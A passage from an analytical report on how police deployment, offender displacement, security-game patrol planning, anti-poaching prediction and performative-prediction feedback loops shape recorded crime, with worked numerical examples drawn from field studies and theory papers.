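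Braga and colleagues raised their own objections to an early version of the Bogotá study. They pointed out that many experimental streets were next to each other, so patrols on one could affect its neighbours. They also noted that the crime categories mixed robbery with property crime and left out burglary. Later police data included burglary and shoplifting. The experiment's handling of nearby streets also partly addresses the first objection, but it leaves fewer unaffected streets for comparison.

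Combining patrols with municipal services gave the most promising result. In the working paper, reported crime fell by 57% on the 75 streets that received both. The fall was 45.6% according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of the published article by a research centre at George Mason University. These streets happened to have more crime at the start, and the working paper's result was significant only with an adjustment for such differences.

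The Bogotá trial also provides evidence on the detection loop. Streets that received only extra patrols had about 0.87 times as many crime reports as they otherwise would have had (calculated here). This is in line with the ratios below 1 in most of the earlier trials, but it is also compatible with no effect. Arrests and drug seizures did not detectably rise either, even though police time had almost doubled. In a survey of about 24,000 people, those on patrolled streets were no more willing than others to report a future crime.

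### What nearby counts can miss

The Bogotá researchers could have missed even complete displacement. They estimated that extra patrols prevented about 74 crimes on the patrolled streets. If all of those crimes had moved to the 52,000 streets nearby, they would have added one crime for every 700 streets over eight months. The spillover the researchers estimated was more than ten times as large, at one crime for every 60 streets, and it still was not statistically significant. Most other evaluations covered far fewer places.

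A wider buffer catches crime that moves further but makes displaced crime harder to detect. If 30 crimes move into an area that normally has 100, the increase is visible. If they spread over an area that normally has 1,000, the increase is within the ordinary variation of about 32 crimes either way (one standard deviation). Many studies looked only one or two blocks away, so they could miss offenders who went further. Braga and colleagues quote a warning by the criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease that some displaced crime will always fall outside the areas and offences under study, so "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue".

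Crime can also move off the street. In Jersey City, some prostitutes began to arrange meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting outside. The observers would have counted this as a fall in prostitution, although part of it was a change of method. Residents may still have been better off. Someone who gives up burglary for online fraud would also disappear from the counts, and the new victims could live anywhere. A three-month trial will also miss offenders who take longer than that to find a new place to work. Evaluations of street crime provide little evidence about organised groups that study enforcement.

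Recorded crime in the buffer also depends on where officers are. Suppose officers discovered 20 of the 100 crimes recorded in the buffer before an operation, and half of their patrols then leave for the target area. If they now discover only ten, recorded crime in the buffer falls to 90 even though actual crime there has not changed. With the target and control figures from the earlier example, the quotient would be +0.33, which looks like diffusion. Officers who stray into the buffer can also make benefits seem to spread, because they deter crime there. In Peterborough, England, officers found it difficult to stay inside their hot spots, and the evaluation reported a diffusion of benefits within 50 metres.

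All the outcomes that Braga and colleagues combined come from official records, so such effects may have influenced their averages. The Jersey City study avoided the first problem by using observers and limited the second by keeping its officers out of the rings. In Bogotá, devices logged patrol locations every 30 seconds, and the researchers estimate that other streets lost only about a minute of police time a day. A shift of patrols is therefore unlikely to explain the results there. But the spillover estimates rely on crimes reported to the police, and only about 27% of victims in the survey said they had reported theirs. The survey covered only 480 streets outside the experiment, far too few to detect one extra crime for every 60 streets.

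## How offenders who watch the police adapt

Offenders who work out the pattern of enforcement can plan around it. Drivers can take another road, and traffickers can send their loads through another region. Researchers cannot detect these changes by measuring crime only in a buffer zone a few streets wide. Economists have measured such changes among drunk drivers, drug traffickers and bank robbers.

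### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of placing drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police had almost never tested drivers for alcohol. The trial covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned some stations to hold every checkpoint at the top-ranked place and others to rotate between the three on random days. A control group held no checkpoints. The other stations held one to three a week, from 7 to 10 p.m., for one to three months.

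Where checkpoints rotated, night-time accidents fell by 35% and night-time deaths by 36%, though the evidence on deaths is weaker (p < 0.08). Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which could be due to chance. The paper's abstract reports falls of 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but its text gives those figures as averages for all stations that held checkpoints.

The officers' own catches would have been misleading. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks passed, and fewer where they checked more often. When the checkpoints rotated, the number held steady. A model trained on catches at the fixed checkpoints would lower its forecast for the main road. Police might take that as a success, but accidents across the area had not clearly fallen. Many drivers had probably changed route instead of staying sober. Accident records could reveal this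 because they also include crashes away from the checkpoints. If a forecasting system had chosen the checkpoints, researchers would call this performative drift, a change in the data caused by using the model.

To explain the drivers' choices, Banerjee and colleagues treated each road as a gamble that also teaches the driver something. (Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines.) Suppose a driver has noticed the crackdown, has since made n trips on a road and has met k checkpoints there. The driver's estimate of the chance of meeting one on the next trip is

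(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β describe what the driver believed at the start. When α + β is large, it takes many trips to change the driver's mind.

The researchers estimated that drivers who knew of the crackdown initially expected a checkpoint on 14.5% of nights on the main road, 11.9% on the second-ranked road and 6.2% on the third. For the third road, α + β was close to zero, so one trip without a checkpoint was enough to make it seem safe. For the second road it was about 8, and few drivers tried it. This would explain an odd result from the week after the campaign. At a final checkpoint on the second road, stations that had previously checked only the main road caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than control stations did. In the model, the missing drivers had moved to the third road, but police held no final checkpoint there to test this.

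Banerjee and colleagues then simulated the best use of 20 checkpoints over 120 days. If drivers were as unfamiliar with checkpoints as those in Rajasthan, police should spread them over 100 days and hold 12 of the 20 away from the main road, which would cut drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the campaign first would increase the reduction to 72%. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about the police's strategy, the best plan would be a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the main road, which would cut drunk driving by 97%. These drivers need only one sign that a campaign has begun, and most of them would see it on the main road. The other 10% of checkpoints stop them from treating the remaining roads as safe.

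Nobody has tried that plan, and the 97% figure depends on drivers holding almost exactly the right beliefs. But the simulations weaken the usual case for secrecy. Police can gain by publishing how often they check, as long as they do not reveal where they will be on a given night.

### Drug routes and bank guards

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, followed drug traffic across Mexico, where the National Action Party (PAN) led a national campaign against traffickers with the support of its mayors. Dell compared municipalities where PAN candidates for mayor had narrowly won with those where they had narrowly lost, since chance largely decides such close elections. After a narrow win, there were 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 residents a year than after a narrow loss. Most of this violence was between traffickers. Dell's evidence suggests that rival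 groups moved in after the crackdown had weakened the local one.

Dell calculated the shortest road route from each producing municipality to the US border or a major port to find out where the drugs went. In the model, a narrow PAN victory closed a municipality to drug traffic, so the shortest routes shifted. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the monthly chance that authorities seized Mexican-made drugs there rose from 5.4% to 7%, and the value of seizures rose by about 18%. The monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8% to 6.2%.

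Extra drug traffic is a more likely cause of the rise in seizures along the new routes than extra policing, because seizures of cocaine, which enters Mexico elsewhere and mostly travels by other roads, did not rise in the same places. The result held when Dell left out municipalities bordering a PAN victory, the only places a typical displacement study would have examined. It was weaker when Dell added elections up to 2010. Dell could not estimate what share of the drugs had moved, because nobody knows how much each area grows or what fraction the authorities seize. A system that learned from seizures would detect a new route only after officers happened to find drugs on it.

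Bank robbers moved a much shorter distance. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, used records of attempted robberies at Italian bank branches from 2000 to 2009. The average branch had about a 7% chance of an attempt each year. Hiring a uniformed private guard to stand outside the door cut this by 35% to 40%, but about half of the robberies prevented at the guarded branch moved to unguarded branches nearby. Nearby branches with guards had no detectable increase.

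The researchers found clear displacement only when they compared branches within squares of one kilometre or less. In larger squares the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. This would make sense if robbers choose a neighbourhood first and then its easiest branch. The banks themselves decided where to post guards, so the estimates depend on statistical controls for local conditions. Robbers can also see at a glance whether a branch has a guard, which they cannot do with a patrol car that passes twice a day.

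Fraudsters can change how an offence looks instead of where it happens. In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, warned banks that their reports of suspected deepfakes (images, audio or video that AI has created or altered) had increased since 2023. Many involved false identity documents. Such documents may lack the flaws that older detection models learned to recognise, so alerts could fall while fraud rose. The reports cover only fakes that someone noticed, so they don't measure how many went undetected.

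### Patrols that an attacker cannot predict

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker observes those frequencies before choosing which target to attack. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014), each side's payoff from an attack depends on whether the target was guarded. The paper describes two systems built on such games. ARMOR set road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigned armed marshals to American flights. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) gives two more examples, Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour and fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro.

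Suppose one patrol must protect a harbour worth 10 to the attacker and a warehouse worth 4, and an attacker who meets the patrol gains nothing. If the patrol is at the harbour with probability p, the attacker expects to gain 10(1 − p) there and 4p at the warehouse. The attacker will choose the larger of the two, so the defender does best by making them equal:

10(1 − p) = 4p

This gives p = 10/14, or about 71%, and limits the attacker's expected gain to about 2.9 whichever site they choose. If the patrol always stayed at the harbour, the attacker would hit the warehouse and gain 4.

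The attacker may know the 71% but must not know where the patrol is on a given night, which regular timing would reveal. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) lets attackers choose where, when and for how long to strike, and finds that irregular visits reduce their expected gain.

Suppose a system sends the patrol wherever the last attack occurred. After an attack on the harbour, the patrol goes there and the attacker hits the warehouse, gaining 4. The patrol then moves to the warehouse, and the attacker returns to the harbour and gains 10. The attacker never meets the patrol and gains an average of 7 per attack, compared with 4 if the patrol had ignored the data and stayed at the harbour.

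| Where the patrol goes | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|
| Always the harbour | 4 |
| Harbour or warehouse, by the toss of a coin | 5 |
| Harbour 71% of the time, at random | 2.9 |
| The site of the last attack | 7 |
| At random, in proportion to past attacks on each target | 2.9 to 3.5 |

The last row, calculated here, shows that a system can learn from past attacks without being so easy for an attacker to steer. If the attacker always picks the target that looks better at the time, 71% of attacks and patrols end up at the harbour, the same patrol split as in the best random plan. A more patient attacker who hits both targets equally often would draw half the patrols to each and gain 3.5. This assumes that every attack enters the records, whether or not a patrol was there. If only patrols discovered attacks, the rule that sent the patrol back and forth after the attacker would instead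 keep it in one place, much as happens when officers are sent only to the top-ranked area.

Korzhyk and colleagues show that a defender can often use the same strategy whether or not attackers study the patrols. This partly answers critics of security games, who object that many attackers never do. In a zero-sum game, where one side loses exactly what the other gains, the defender's best strategy is the same in both cases. Real games are rarely zero-sum, since a terrorist may value publicity that does the defender no harm. But for a broad class of other games, including the airport game, they proved that the best strategy against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium strategy against one who cannot. The result can fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once, as a smuggling group with many vehicles could.

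### Learning how offenders choose

The 71% is safe against a clever attacker and wasteful against a careless one. If the attacker picks a target by tossing a coin, the patrol should stay at the harbour, which cuts the average gain from 2.9 to 2. Researchers therefore try to estimate from data how well offenders choose. A common formula makes the probability of attacking target i proportional to

e^(k × Uᵢ)

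where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain there and k measures how closely choices follow gains. Suppose the patrol is at the harbour 60% of the time, so that the harbour offers 4 and the warehouse 2.4. With k = 0 the attacker chooses blindly and hits the harbour half the time. With k = 0.5 this rises to 69%, and with k = 3 to 99%.

Milind Tambe, whose research group worked on the airport system, also studied ordinary urban crime. *Understanding Police Force Resource Allocation using Adversarial Optimal Transport with Incomplete Information* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2024) describes a 2016 model from that group, by Zhang and colleagues, which learned how opportunistic criminals behave. It used a dynamic Bayesian network, in which the situation in one police shift depends, with some probability, on the situation in the shift before. Hu and colleagues model a more dangerous opponent, an organiser who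 knows the police's plan and can distort where patrols go by making some neighbourhoods look more criminal than they are. Their model is theoretical, and they do not show that any real group has done this.

Fitting such models requires many observed attacks under different patrol plans. Much of the work has therefore moved to nature reserves, where rangers log their routes by GPS and poachers keep returning. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) argues that earlier models were too simple to capture poachers' behaviour, and instead uses a diffusion model, the type of AI best known for generating images. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses the locations of attacks to infer what poachers want, in a simulated version of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon with 23 possible patrol schedules and 23 targets. Both approaches are mathematically far more flexible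 than the airport system, but neither is a substitute for a test with real rangers.

### Field tests of anti-poaching patrols

Nearly all poaching records are discovered crime, the kind of data that drives runaway feedback in the urn model. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) calls animals "silent victims", and rangers learn of a snare only by finding it. Tambe's group and its partners built PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, to predict where snares are and to plan patrols. To limit the problem, one version discards records of finding nothing in places that rangers had barely searched.

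In the first test, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park spent a month in two areas they had rarely visited but the model rated as risky. They found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of earlier months, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). The test had no control group, so the result could have been due to luck or extra effort.

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) report stronger tests in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, sorted them by predicted risk and did not tell the rangers how each area was classified. The table gives results for both periods at Murchison Falls and the first at Srepok. The combined totals and averages are this report's own calculations.

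| Park and predicted risk | Square kilometres patrolled | With signs of poaching | Distance patrolled per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 54 | 23 (43%) | 5.0 km |
| Murchison Falls, medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 2.1 km |
| Murchison Falls, low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 2.5 km |
| Srepok, high | 42 | 14 (33%) | 2.5 km |
| Srepok, medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.8 km |
| Srepok, low | 36 | 0 (0%) | 2.3 km |

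The result from Srepok, in Cambodia, is more convincing than the one from Murchison Falls. At Murchison Falls, rangers covered twice as much ground per square kilometre in the high-risk areas, perhaps because they already suspected those areas, and rangers find more poaching where they search more. Per kilometre walked, they found slightly more squares with poaching in the medium-risk areas than in the high-risk ones. At Srepok, rangers searched all three risk groups about equally hard, and the model still separated the groups well.

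Rangers at Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with two or three hundred in a usual month. That comparison has no control group, and the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016. The tests show that the model can help rangers find snares in neglected places. They do not show whether poachers then set fewer snares, because they were too short and measured the wrong outcome.

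The patrol planner does not aim at that outcome either. Its goal is to maximise the sum, over all squares, of

P(poachers attack) × P(rangers find the snare, given an attack)

A patrol that frightens poachers away lowers the first factor and therefore the score. The researchers defend the goal by arguing that every snare removed may save an animal, which is a better argument than police could make for most arrests. But by one estimate rangers find only about 10% of snares, so most of the benefit of patrols would have to come from deterring poachers from setting them.

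### What offenders can find out

In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) looked for that benefit in patrol records from both Ugandan parks for 2010 to 2016. They modelled the chance of finding signs of poaching in each square kilometre from its general attractiveness to poachers and the current and past patrol effort there. Earlier studies that ignored current effort could mistake a change in searching for a change in poaching.

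More past patrolling was associated with less poaching in every comparison. In Queen Elizabeth park, an increase of one standard deviation in a month's patrolling lowered the odds of finding poaching the next month by about 15%, and the same increase over a year lowered them by 26% the next year (calculated here from the coefficients). The paper gives no margins of error. Several of its coefficients for the two parks agree almost to the third decimal place, which would rarely happen with separate data.

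Poachers in Queen Elizabeth park had little chance to study the rangers directly, since only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations were sightings of poachers. Xu and colleagues reasoned that poachers learn about patrols mainly when their snares disappear, and found that past discoveries of poaching deterred more than past patrolling did. Over a year, one standard deviation more discoveries lowered the odds of poaching by 40%. But in the one-month comparison, past patrolling had the larger effect.

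They also concluded that poachers moved to neighbouring squares, because poaching was more likely in a square when rangers had recently found signs of it in an adjacent one. That pattern could equally mean that poaching clusters in place and time, as near-repeat burglaries do. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) reports that poaching was also more likely after patrols increased in adjacent squares, which would be better evidence of displacement, and builds this effect into a patrol planner.

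Many offenders miss openings that a security game assumes they would use. Mastrobuoni found that the handover between patrols at police shift changes made a robbery 30% less likely to lead to an arrest. Robbers could in principle have learned these times, but there was no evidence that they exploited them. In Rajasthan, drivers initially expected the crackdown to last about three days, because earlier campaigns had been short. Rational choice theory in criminology allows for such mistakes. As Zhao and Tang (2018) describe it in *Crime in Urban Areas*, offenders act with a purpose but within the limits of their ability and information.

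A planner that overestimates what offenders know will spread patrols over places that few of them would consider, while one that underestimates it will be slow to detect when they move. A model fitted to past behaviour can make either mistake once patrols change, because the offenders in its data were responding to the old patrols.

### Finding crime and preventing it

Even with a perfect forecast of where crime will occur, police would not know where a patrol would prevent the most crime. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made this argument about profiling in his 2007 book *Against Prediction*, partly in reply to economists who had defended targeting searches to maximize what they find.

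In 2001, the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd proposed a test for racial bias in car searches. If officers only want to find as much contraband as possible, they will search a group more when searches of its members succeed more often. Members of that group will respond by carrying less, until the success rates are equal across groups. Equal rates would therefore suggest that officers were trying to find contraband rather than acting on prejudice. On a Maryland highway, about a third of searches succeeded for both Black and white drivers, although police searched Black drivers far more often.

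Harcourt replied that maximizing successful searches does not necessarily minimize crime. If police concentrate on one group, people in the other group face fewer searches and may offend more. Total crime rises if the neglected group responds more strongly to enforcement than the targeted one. The effect on crime therefore depends on how much each group's offending changes when policing changes, which police cannot infer from the group's current offending rate.

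The same reasoning applies to areas. Suppose police have 100 patrol hours to divide between two areas. Area A has 100 crimes, and each patrol hour there prevents 0.2 crimes. Area B has 60 crimes, and each patrol hour there prevents 0.5.

| Use of the 100 hours | Crimes in A | Crimes in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patrols | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| All in A | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| All in B | 100 | 10 | 110 |

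A forecast would correctly rank A as the area with more crime, but sending every patrol there would leave 30 more crimes in total than sending them all to B. If officers who spend all 100 patrol hours in one area discover half of the crimes that still occur there, they will log 40 crimes in A or five in B. A system that counts discoveries as success would therefore rate the worse plan eight times as highly. It would also keep favoring A, because A has at least 80 crimes and B at most 60 however police divide the hours, so officers always discover more crimes per hour in A.

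This example uses numbers that favour Harcourt's argument. If 100 hours of patrol cut crime by 20% in either area, they would prevent 20 crimes in A and 12 in B, and the forecast would correctly point to A. B would be the better choice only if the percentage cut there were more than about 1.67 times the cut in A. The hot spots trials show that patrols reduce crime in high-crime places. But most of them compared high-crime places with each other, so they do not show whether the same patrols would have prevented more crime in a place with less of it.

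Harcourt's argument also does not imply that police should put every hour into one area. The first patrols in an area probably prevent more crime than later ones, so police would prevent the most crime by dividing their hours so that an extra hour would prevent as many crimes in one area as in the other. To find that division, they would have to vary their patrols and measure the results with data that do not depend on where officers were, such as the accident counts used in Rajasthan.

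## Separating real change in crime from change the system caused

Recorded crime in a patrolled area can change because officers find a larger or smaller share of the crime that occurs (detection), because patrols prevent more or less crime than before (deterrence), or because crime moves into or out of the area (displacement). It can also change for reasons unrelated to policing, such as a new nightclub or a cold winter. Police need to respond differently to each of these, but the records show only their combined effect.

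### Four causes of the same change

Suppose C crimes occur in an area. Victims and witnesses report a share r of them, and officers discover a share d of the rest. The number of recorded crimes is then

C × (r + (1 − r) × d)

Suppose an area has 100 crimes before a police operation. Residents report 40 and officers discover 10% of the other 60, which makes 46 records. Extra patrols then cut crime to 80 and raise the discovery rate to 40%. Residents now report 32 crimes and officers discover about 19 of the other 48, for a total of about 51 records. Recorded crime has risen by 11% even though crime has fallen by 20%. With this higher discovery rate, crime would have to fall by more than 28% before recorded crime fell.

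A system retrained on these records would rate the area as worse than before and keep sending patrols. That may be the right decision, since the patrols prevented 20 crimes, but the system would have recommended them even more strongly if they had prevented none.

Counting reported crime separately gives the right answer here, because reports fall by a fifth, from 40 to 32, just as crime does. This method stops working if the patrols also change how willing people are to report. If the reporting rate rose from 40% to 50%, residents would report 40 of the 80 crimes, and the reported count would stay at 40 even though crime had fallen.

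The next table shows each cause separately. In every row, residents report 40% of crimes and the number of records rises from 46 to 55.

| Cause | Crimes in the area (100 before) | Share of unreported crime that officers discover (10% before) | Reported crimes (40 before) | Crime in the whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: officers search harder | 100 | 25% | 40 | Unchanged |
| Deterrence: patrols leave and crime rises | 128 | 5% | 51 | Up by 28 |
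| Displacement: crime arrives from a patrolled area | 120 | 10% | 48 | Unchanged |
| Outside change | 120 | 10% | 48 | Up by 20 |

More patrols would help most in the second row and least in the first, where crime has not risen. Police can identify the first row from the reported count, but they cannot tell the other three apart without also knowing where patrols went, what happened in other areas, and what would have happened without the change in patrols.

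Different records can move in opposite directions during a real operation. Braga and colleagues describe an experiment in Mesa, Arizona, in which officers checked number plates by hand at hot spots. Drug calls rose by 35% in the short term. In the long term, calls about car theft fell by 75% and calls about crimes against people fell by 46%, though some of the crime against people seems to have moved elsewhere. A system that learned from drug calls would have sent more patrols to these places, while one that learned from car theft calls would have withdrawn them.

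Random assignment can remove outside change from the comparison. *Fifteen Minutes per Day Keeps the Violence Away*, a trial of foot patrols in 21 hot spots, compared days with and without patrols. Officers discovered similar numbers of crimes on both, though the researchers had expected more on patrol days. Extra detection by patrols therefore seems to have added little to the crime records there.

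Without such an experiment, more data of the same kind may not help. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify drift by which part of the data-generating process has changed. They point out that different causes can produce similar changes in the data but need different remedies. The hardest case is a hidden common cause. Suppose sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If more patients arrive severely ill, the treatment will seem to work less well even though its effect on any given patient hasn't changed.

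In place-based prediction, patrols can be a hidden common cause of both past and future crime records. Officers who stay in an area through March and April add to the records for both months, and the model uses the March records to predict the April ones. If commanders start to move patrols every week, past records will predict future ones less well, even though offenders' behavior has not changed. PredPol's formula does not include patrols, and Barboza and colleagues note that when the common cause is missing from the data, observation alone cannot establish whether the underlying relation has stayed the same.

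### The deterrence loop

Deterrence works in the opposite direction to a detection loop. Patrols prevent crime, so recorded crime falls, which lowers the forecast. The system then sends the patrols elsewhere, and crime returns.

Suppose an area has 100 burglaries a year without patrols and 70 with them, and victims report every one. The software recommends patrols wherever last year's count was above 80. After a year with 100 burglaries, patrols begin and the count falls to 70. Police then withdraw the patrols because the count is below 80, and the next year has 100 burglaries again. The area averages 85 burglaries a year, although permanent patrols would have kept it at 70. Anyone looking only at the latest figures would think each withdrawal was justified and that the rise that followed was a new crime wave.

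This happens because the threshold lies between 70 and 100. With a threshold of 60, the patrols would stay. Police can also respond gradually, by assigning k patrol hours for every burglary recorded the year before. If each hour prevents s burglaries, then

hours next year = k × (100 − s × hours this year)

This equation balances at one level of patrols. Any departure from that level changes direction each year and grows or shrinks by the factor k × s. With k = 1.5 and s = 0.4, the factor is 0.6, and yearly burglaries run 100, 40, 76, 54, 67 and so on, settling at 62.5. With k = 3 and the same s, the factor is 1.2. Police respond to 100 burglaries with 300 hours of patrols, more than enough to prevent them all. The next forecast is zero, the patrols leave, and the 100 burglaries return. Sustained oscillation therefore requires both a strong response to the forecast and effective patrols.

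In this example, police could stop the oscillation by changing patrols more slowly. If they moved only a quarter of the way towards the recommended hours each year, burglary would settle smoothly even with k = 3. But slowness can also cause cycles when hot spots take time to build up and police take time to move. Late crime data caused such cycles in the model in *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, which measures the delay in multiples of the time that a burglary's effect on later risk takes to fade.

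With a delay of 0.5, crime settled at a steady level. A delay of 5 produced lasting cycles of too much and too little enforcement. With a delay of 50, the information was so old that patrols had little connection with current crime, and crime fluctuated slightly and irregularly. In one setting, the cycles began at a delay of about 2.5. If a burglary's effect fades over ten days, as in the earlier example of PredPol's formula, that delay would be about 25 days (calculated here). Even with a delay of 5, average crime was lower than when patrols never moved (1.03 compared with 1.2 on the model's scale).

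*Global Bifurcations and Pattern Formation in Target-Offender-Guardian Crime Models* (2025) also finds limits on how strongly police should respond. In its model, crime stays evenly spread when the strength of the response is within a certain range, but can form permanent hot spots or cycles outside it. The evidence for cycles comes from models like this one, because the field trials did not follow forecasts long enough to show them.

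Crime does not always return when patrols leave. *Dissipation and displacement of hotspots in reaction-diffusion models of crime*, a 2010 paper by Martin Short and colleagues, uses a model in which each burglary raises the risk in a zone around it. Plus Magazine explains that no hot spot forms from local crimes if these zones stay apart, or if they overlap so much that the risk spreads out evenly. If they overlap only a little, nearby burglaries reinforce each other and a hot spot can grow from a small chance cluster. When police suppress it, another forms elsewhere because the conditions that produced it still exist there. "You hit one and it pops up somewhere else," the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Finding coolable hot spots for crime*.

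Other hot spots in the model start only after a large spike in crime, such as when a new drug market draws offenders in. Small clusters of crime die out by themselves under these conditions, so these hot spots did not come back after police suppressed them. Mathematicians call hot spots that grow from small clusters supercritical and those that need a large spike subcritical. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who worked on the model, told Science News that mapping alone would not lead anyone to suspect the difference between the two types.

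Local crime records fall just as far when police suppress a supercritical hot spot as when they suppress a subcritical one. The system can safely withdraw patrols from the subcritical hot spot, but crime from the supercritical one has moved elsewhere. Zipkin, Short and Bertozzi (2014) note that sending police to hot spots has sometimes dispersed them and sometimes only displaced them. Field studies have measured little displacement, which could mean that most hot spots are subcritical or that new ones formed outside the studies' buffer zones.

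### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes a general problem that includes both detection and deterrence loops. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome. Crime forecasts are one of the paper's examples, since the patrols that follow may deter crime.

In performative prediction, the probability distribution of the data depends on the model in use. D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear after an agency starts using a model with parameters θ. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift caused by using the model performative and all other drift intrinsic.

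Each retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data distribution can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the error that training minimises curves around its lowest point, and so how firmly the data determine the best parameters. The constant β limits how much the slope of that error can change when the data or parameters change. Retraining settles if each change in the model alters the data so little that the next change must be smaller. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

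In the patrol hours example, if training minimises squared error, γ equals β and the condition is ε < 1, where ε is k × s. If ε is 0.6, nine rounds of retraining shrink an initial departure to about 1% of its size. If ε is 1.2, the condition fails. Retraining can still settle in some problems that fail the condition, but Perdomo and colleagues showed that it can also keep changing the model for ever.

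In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the prediction is below 0.5 and doesn't otherwise. In policing, this would mean that any forecast of at least 0.5 brings a patrol that prevents the burglary. After a forecast of 1, the records show no burglary, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. No patrol comes, the burglary happens, and retraining gives 1 again.

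### Why a stable model can be wrong or harmful

The forecast with the lowest squared error in that example is exactly 50%. It leads the police to patrol every day, which prevents every burglary, so the forecast is wrong every day. It is also unstable, because retraining on records without burglaries would lower it to 0, the patrols would stop, and the burglaries would return. Residents would be better off if the police kept this inaccurate model and never retrained it.

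A stable model can also be harmful. Once runaway feedback has sent all patrols to one area, retraining on the crime they discover produces the same forecast. The forecast fits the records perfectly even if another area has nearly as much crime. Stability means that the model fits the records it helped to produce, which can differ from the actual pattern of crime.

Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish the stable model from the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error once its own influence on the data has taken effect. Their biased-coin example can be adapted to two areas. Suppose the daily chance of a new record would be 60% in one and 40% in the other if forecasts had no influence, and that for every point a forecast is above or below 50%, the actual chance moves 0.3 points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are about 64% and 36%, which match the resulting records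 but exaggerate the original difference. The optimal forecasts are 75% and 25%, although the actual chances become only 67.5% and 32.5%. The optimal forecasts have a lower average error than the stable ones because more lopsided records are easier to predict.

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyses this incentive for yes-or-no outcomes. When predictions tend to confirm themselves, minimising the error after deployment pushes outcomes towards the extremes. It can favour understating the risk when predictions tend to defeat themselves, as with deterrence. For a natural burglary risk of 80% and a moderately strong response, the paper's formula gives an optimal forecast of 63% and an actual risk of 67%, compared with an actual risk of 66% under an unbiased forecast (all calculated here). The small difference arises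 because the understated forecast leads to less policing, which leaves burglary more predictable.

Stability and optimality both leave out the burglaries that patrols prevent and the innocent people they stop. They also don't measure how the system compares with having no system at all, which a city needs to know before buying one. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework cannot define the effect of deployment, because it always assumes that some model is in use.

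The original framework also assumes that the world responds to each model as if it were the first, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The drivers in Rajasthan instead judged a new crackdown by how short earlier ones had been. Later versions of the theory let past models affect current data.

### Mixing self-caused and outside change

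Until recently the theory also left out everything else that changes crime. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add it by writing the distribution at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) × D(θ) + αₜ × Pₜ

D(θ) is the part that responds to the model. Pₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ is its share of the data, between 0 and 1. In the symbols used above, the condition for retraining becomes

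ε < γ / ((1 − α) × β)

where α is the smallest outside share during the period. The condition is easier to meet than the original one. If a quarter of the data comes from the outside part, the factor of 1.2 in the patrol example falls to 0.9, and the swings die out.

Outside change also moves the stable model that retraining follows. The extra error that Lee and Zrnic allow for grows with the total distance this model moves. Frequent retraining therefore works well when the outside world changes slowly, but badly when it changes fast and unpredictably.

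The formula assumes that the model doesn't affect the outside part and that the same model always brings the same response. Both assumptions may fail for crime. A recession could bring in new burglars unfamiliar with police patterns, so an outside change would also alter the response to patrols. A new road could let smugglers avoid a checkpoint they previously had to pass. Lee and Zrnic also keep conditions on the error similar to those of Perdomo and colleagues.

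An agency sees only the total change in crime, so it cannot tell how much of that change its system caused. If recorded burglaries fall by 20 after a new model arrives, the whole fall could be a response to the model, or it could have outside causes. The records are equally consistent with both explanations.

### What drift alarms can detect

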